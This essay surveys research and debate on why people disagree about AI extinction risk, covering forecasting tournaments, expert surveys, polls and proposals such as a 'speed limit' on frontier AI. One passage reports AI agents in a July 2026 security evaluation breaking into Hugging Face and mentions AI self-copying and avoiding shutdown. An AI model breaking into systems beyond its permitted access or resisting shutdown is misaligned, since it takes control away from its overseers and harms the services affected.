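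Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their dispute would be over by 2030. The real participants found no disagreement of this kind in eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask them what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which might have changed their views more.

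### Slow change or fast

The two camps disagreed mostly about the longer run. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

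The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which the skeptics thought was a poor way to predict anything.

The two groups nearly agreed in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. This question covered many more disasters than the original one, so the skeptics' answer doesn't show that they expect extinction eventually. Still, the longer period probably matters more than the longer list, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity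 before 2100, the median was 1 percent for the skeptics and 32 percent for the concerned participants.

Both camps can state their premises, and those premises support their conclusions. Someone who thinks AI will need four more centuries to overtake humanity has a good reason to be calm about this century, regardless of what they want to be true.

### Waiting for one's own side

The table also contains the best evidence for group influence. The median skeptic would be at 1 percent if superforecasters as a group changed their minds and at 0.02 percent if they didn't, a fiftyfold difference. The concerned would drop to 6 percent if respected alignment researchers changed their minds. Each camp expected to learn much less from the other camp's experts, and the median skeptic would not move at all if alignment researchers changed their minds.

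An innocent explanation is that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something new. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than plain deference. The concerned evidently had in mind alignment researchers becoming less worried, and a skeptic whose estimate of the risk is already near zero would learn little from that. But as Herd pointed out, people trust experts partly because those experts agree with them. If everyone in a camp waits for the others to change their minds first, the whole camp can keep its view for a long time. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute listed motivated reasoning among the possible reasons that the groups converged so little, but did not test for it.

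Such stalemates are common. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory, though many ended up with a more nuanced one. One of them said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider." All 29 came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, so the study leaves out collaborations that ended because someone walked out. The AI result looks ordinary by comparison, but motivated reasoning may still have contributed to it, since scholars can be loyal to a theory too.

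### What podcast guests disagree about

Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a much larger sample in *Why They Disagree*, drawn from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

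Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models judged whether one person could hold both. They judged 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs contradictory. The figure was 37 percent for arguments about jobs and 26 percent for arguments about AI and human relationships, where the supposed opponents were often talking about different things.

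The models then looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If every kind of premise were equally contentious, each would produce disagreements in proportion to how often speakers used it. That gives an expected share to compare with the actual one:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
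|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the remaining 4 percent or so. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast advanced AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun, an optimist, expects AI to improve gradually, with defenses keeping pace, much as spam filters did. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because very complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, and nobody would get a second chance.

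Koçak and colleagues warn that they analyzed people's stated reasons, which may not be why those people hold their views. This is a serious limit, because a debate driven by money and loyalty could produce the same table. Kunda's motivated reasoner builds a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, so the motive never appears as a premise. Such a reasoner also has the most freedom when arguing about causes and forecasts, because current facts are easier to check.

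Values may also be harder for the method to detect, because speakers left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. The researchers answer that the institute's participants had two months in which hidden conflicts of value could have surfaced, and that they also ended up disagreeing mainly about what AI will do. This reasonably supports the view that the camps want similar things, but it does little to explain why they expect different outcomes.

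### Does ignorance explain low concern?

Another possibility is that many skeptics have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people who received the invitation. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

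Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it.

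But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and the cause could easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI read about it and some work on it professionally. Safety researchers, who were 9 percent of the sample, were the best informed about these concepts and by far the most worried.

Field's survey included a direct test in which each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed participants' views. But five minutes of reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. The institute's skeptics had a far stronger one, and after a median of 80 hours their estimate had moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

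*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change in opinion. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered counterarguments from Kestin, a physicist, and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

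This is roughly what should happen if people are weighing evidence, because an argument should change someone's view only the first time they hear it. But the audience had come to hear one side's advocate, who also co-wrote the study, and some may have felt pressure to agree with him an hour later. The study had no comparison group, and a talk by a skeptic might have pushed the same newcomers just as far the other way. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well also gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, which is hard to reconcile with Field's explanation. That may only be because uninformed skeptics didn't come to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

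Ignorance probably explains some of the low concern among people who have never looked into AI risk, but it can't explain the views of skeptics who have studied it.

### Have people changed their minds?

Some of the people concerned about AI risk have lowered their estimates of it, at least a little. Three of the six who did so in 2023 gave the same reason, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60 percent to 30 percent, partly for that reason.

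The skeptics said in 2023 that theory did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in a report that August. The break-in was a real demonstration, though the 2023 question asked about an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It is unknown whether the incident changed the views of any of the 11 skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that someone who expects AI to be dangerous would tend to see such an event as alarming, while someone who doesn't would suspect that it met the definition only on a technicality. Either different priors or treating arguments as soldiers would produce that split.

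Predictions about what AI can do are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts, and by September 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent. The Olympiad result is therefore evidence for trusting the experts over the superforecasters on the pace of AI, with a Bayes factor of about 3.7.

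The experts did worse on climate technology, however, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Accuracy was also unrelated to views on existential risk. A skeptic who was wrong about the Olympiad has learned something about how fast AI is advancing, but not directly about whether it will kill people. Participants in the 2023 study had more or less anticipated this. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12 percent, and the concerned expected to be slightly less worried than if it did not.

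Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, did change his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel publicly explained this change, but it concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be.

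For many experts, the risk from AI depends on how fast it progresses. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert put it at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. An expert who gave those answers in June and has since adopted a forecast like Patel's should, by their own estimates, now put the risk well above 2 percent.

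## Whether changing AI policy requires taking sides

Governments will decide how to regulate AI whether or not the two camps ever agree about the danger. Anyone who wants to influence that decision probably has to back a policy, find allies and oppose somebody. They can do this without treating arguments as soldiers, by admitting the flaws in a law while campaigning for it, though they may be punished politically for doing so.

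### Law and elections

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay did not ask readers to be apolitical, and he made a large political demand himself in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April 2026. It argues that only an internationally enforced ban can stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, Yudkowsky would leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks cities and countries can try different laws. But he argues that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban would have to apply everywhere. He wants countries to gather the specialized chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, with a conventional airstrike as the last resort against a country that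 builds an unsupervised one.

In his view, smaller victories would achieve almost nothing. Stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but if one AI company closes, its researchers move elsewhere and its rivals buy the chips. He thinks violence is wrong, and that it would be futile for the same reason. This argument depends on his premise that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so that a short delay only postpones everyone's death. Someone who thinks researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer has a reason to want partial measures too.

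Yudkowsky also mocks critics who, by his account, reject the danger because believing in it might lead somebody to violence. His version is a caricature, but anyone who did reason that way would be treating a factual claim as an enemy soldier. His criticism of his allies was more useful. When people proposing a national ban on new datacenters asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. Someone who treated arguments as soldiers would have kept quiet about that weakness. The ban's proponents later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, though he isn't sure his comment made the difference.

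Nine days later, Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, asked how such a law would ever pass without an electoral movement behind it. Kuperman is less confident than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but thinks that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should also accept the need for an electoral movement. Congress often ignores popular policies when doing so doesn't threaten its members' seats. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed the Cuban embargo than supported it since 1999, but it is still in place.

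The Cuban example fits the argument well, because a small group of committed voters in Florida helped keep the embargo going. The marijuana example fits less well. An organized movement has sought legalization for decades and won in many states, but Congress still hasn't acted, so a movement may be necessary but not enough.

Kuperman adds that opponents of regulation are already paying for campaigns and have pledged billions of dollars. That figure looks high, but the sums involved are still large. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that can raise unlimited money for campaigns, had $31 million at the end of the second quarter after giving $20 million to affiliated groups. The group says it supports a "strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework".

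The post ends by promoting a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds work on AI safety. A commenter objected, using hypothetical numbers, that a 10 percent chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins is plainly better than a 1 percent chance of electing an ally while persuading nobody else. Kuperman replied that people can pursue both, and that politicians won't listen until they see that voters care. If he is right about politicians, a candidacy with no real chance of winning could still be worthwhile because it would make the eventual winner easier to persuade.

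An older objection on LessWrong defends soldiering itself. One commenter imagined a Roman crowd that has begun to take a flight of birds as a sign that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions. Someone who explains that birds carry no messages is right, but may get the heretics killed. Another commenter argued that treating politics as off limits is itself a bias, because it makes both sides look equally irrational, and abolitionists and slave owners were not. This commenter cited Lysander Spooner, who argued in 1845 that the US Constitution forbade slavery and later that it had no authority at all. (Spooner may simply have changed his mind in between.)

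The reply was that people who defend their allies' bad arguments for show may end up believing them. Little and Nunnari's experiment with assigned sides supports this worry. The commenter with the birds could avoid the problem by not mentioning them and arguing instead that killing heretics is cruel. If that failed, the case for lying would be a moral one that psychology can't settle.

### Choosing allies

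In September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He reasoned that most AI safety campaigners lean left, while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. He told the audience that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, and would threaten human survival. He also called for a campaign to stigmatize its developers as traitors to the species and to label the technology evil.

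When Miller posted the speech on a forum for effective altruists, one reader asked whether he really shared the conference's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, saying it would be manipulative to pretend. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. He had no objection to modest genetic improvement but opposed replacing humanity with machines. Another reader disputed the speech's claim that people worry more about AI the more they know about it. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI *safety*. That version is easier to defend but much less impressive, because these people, like Field's experts, may have been worried before they learned about the subject.

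On LessWrong, people argued about whether to have such allies at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, appreciated some of Miller's work but objected to the insults in Miller's social media posts. One commenter suspected that "norms of discourse" were a pretext for excluding outsiders, and said that Habryka and Yudkowsky broke the same norms. The commenter also warned that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether to work with this community, and that conservatives had more power to set the terms. Someone else replied that "conservatives" was too broad a word. They thought the conference's faction had less influence on Republican policy than technology investors and foreign policy hawks, and could decide the outcome only where Democrats disagreed with other Republicans, as on antitrust.

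It is hard to tell from outside whether Habryka objected to Miller's manners or his politics. Either way, he was criticizing someone on his own side of the AI debate. Criticizing an ally may end the alliance, but keeping quiet leads the public to associate warnings about AI with whatever else the ally says.

Miller's wish to have people call superintelligence evil also conflicts with the view of the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who argued in 2026 that people should moralize AI as little as possible, and should let evidence about consequences guide them when they do. He and his colleagues surveyed people about particular uses of AI and found that 43 percent opposed self-driving cars. Opposition alone isn't moralization, since someone may just think the cars crash too often, so the researchers looked for people who said they would not change their minds however much good an application did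 or however little harm.

Such people may be what a campaign needs, because they won't leave when the next model turns out to be useful. In the discussion under Inzlicht's article, a defender of the moralizers argued that AI companies already have money and lobbyists, and that committed critics may be the only ones with the energy to oppose them, provided their criticisms are accurate. Refusing to weigh benefits is also sometimes reasonable. Most people wouldn't reconsider their opposition to slavery if someone showed them that it raised output. But the consequences of AI are still so uncertain that people who fix their views now may turn out to be wrong.

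### Has AI become a party issue?

If views of AI had already split by party, arguing about it would risk setting off the reactions that Taber and Lodge saw over gun control. Polls from the fall of 2026 show only a partial split. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, asked whether they put safety or innovation first and what they thought of the president's AI policy.

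| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Disapprove of it (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 50% | 18% |

Republicans and Democrats want fairly similar things from AI policy but disagree sharply about the politician in charge of it, though 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of that politician.

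Rivalry with China may divide people more. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The respondents disagreed over policy, but most accepted that the danger is possible.

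The parties may still take opposing sides on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. That gives Democratic candidates a reason to campaign on AI and could make Republican voters suspicious of regulation.

### Present harms and extinction

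The split among AI's critics is older than any split over AI between the political parties. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how two groups came to see each other as rivals after an open letter in March 2023 asked AI labs to pause for six months. One group worried mainly about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and mistreatment of workers, and the other worried about future systems that nobody could control. The paper calls the stereotypes of these groups "Ethics" and "Alignment".

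People in the first group complained that talk of extinction took money and attention from real victims and helped companies by making their products sound powerful. People in the second complained that the first group mocked their fears as a fetish or a religion. The paper finds that the groups do disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that many of their other disagreements follow from this one. But both groups distrusted AI companies and wanted to deal with competitive pressure and weak accountability, and many people held combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The paper warns that when people sort themselves into two camps, each camp loses the members whose unexpected support for an idea might persuade the rest.

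By 2026 the rivalry had softened in places. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) comes from the tradition of criticizing technology companies for what they do now. Karpf agrees with the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but they disagree about whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The public doesn't seem to see these as separate causes either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But a participant in the LessWrong dispute said that an alliance with artists who oppose AI had already fallen apart.

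### A speed limit for AI research

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law with real costs and benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development but wants to slow it down. His plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results.

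David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb these fixed costs, while companies making many small custom models cannot.

A supporter of the plan should concede several costs:

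- Slower research delays whatever good AI will do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a much stronger model arrived every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of AI research half the time.
- American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One 90-day delay could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and repeated delays could use up all of it.
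- Compliance is easier for large companies. Two state laws that Amodei cites as models spare companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups deny this frees them from the burden.
- Anthropic is a leading company and could gain from rules that hold back its rivals.

An opponent should concede some benefits:

- People get time to find problems in a model before it helps design its successor. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and says this helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
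- A law can make competitors wait together. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which suggests how hard it is for one company to go slowly alone.
- Someone outside the company could stop a dangerous model before the company uses it, even if the company would rather take the chance.

The two sides could negotiate some of the details they dispute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection to a proposed cutoff at 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what goes into leading models. Parekh describes the plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so a higher cutoff might satisfy both men on that point. But it would also leave out smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen point out that small models which anyone can download and modify carry risks of their own.

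People who make all these concessions, and so agree on the law's benefits and drawbacks, can still disagree about whether to pass it. Suppose the law would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by a tenth. The median concerned participant put that risk at 20 percent at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's study. At that estimate, the law has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a few months' delay seems minor by comparison. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12 percent, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 8,300, and the lost medical research may matter more. A skeptic could still support the law because of cyberattacks, and a concerned person who agrees with Yudkowsky could reject it as far too weak.

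### Conceding points in public

Some people argue for a side while still criticizing their allies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is concerned about AI risk and sees much to criticize in Amodei's essay, even though it could help his side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make AI safe. Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stronger laws on frontier AI and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

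Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who hosts discussions on technology, has tried to build such concessions into a format she calls an "anti-debate". She asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to be very dangerous, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and company executives. They began with an ordinary debate. Then, as Boeree describes it, each had to steelman the other's view and attack his own arguments, and both looked for a synthesis or a new solution. She calls the format experimental, and she still asked viewers which man they found more compelling, although the exercise was meant to get away from winning.

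Boeree reported no measurements of whether either man or the audience changed their minds. The closest evidence comes from adversarial collaborations, where people learned to describe their opponents' views well but kept most of their own. A policy discussion might do better, because people who can't agree on the risk may still agree on a cutoff or a waiting period. It might do worse, because both speakers take a side in public before anyone asks them to be fair. Boeree could test this by having some pairs steelman first and debate afterward, and by polling each audience before and after, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.
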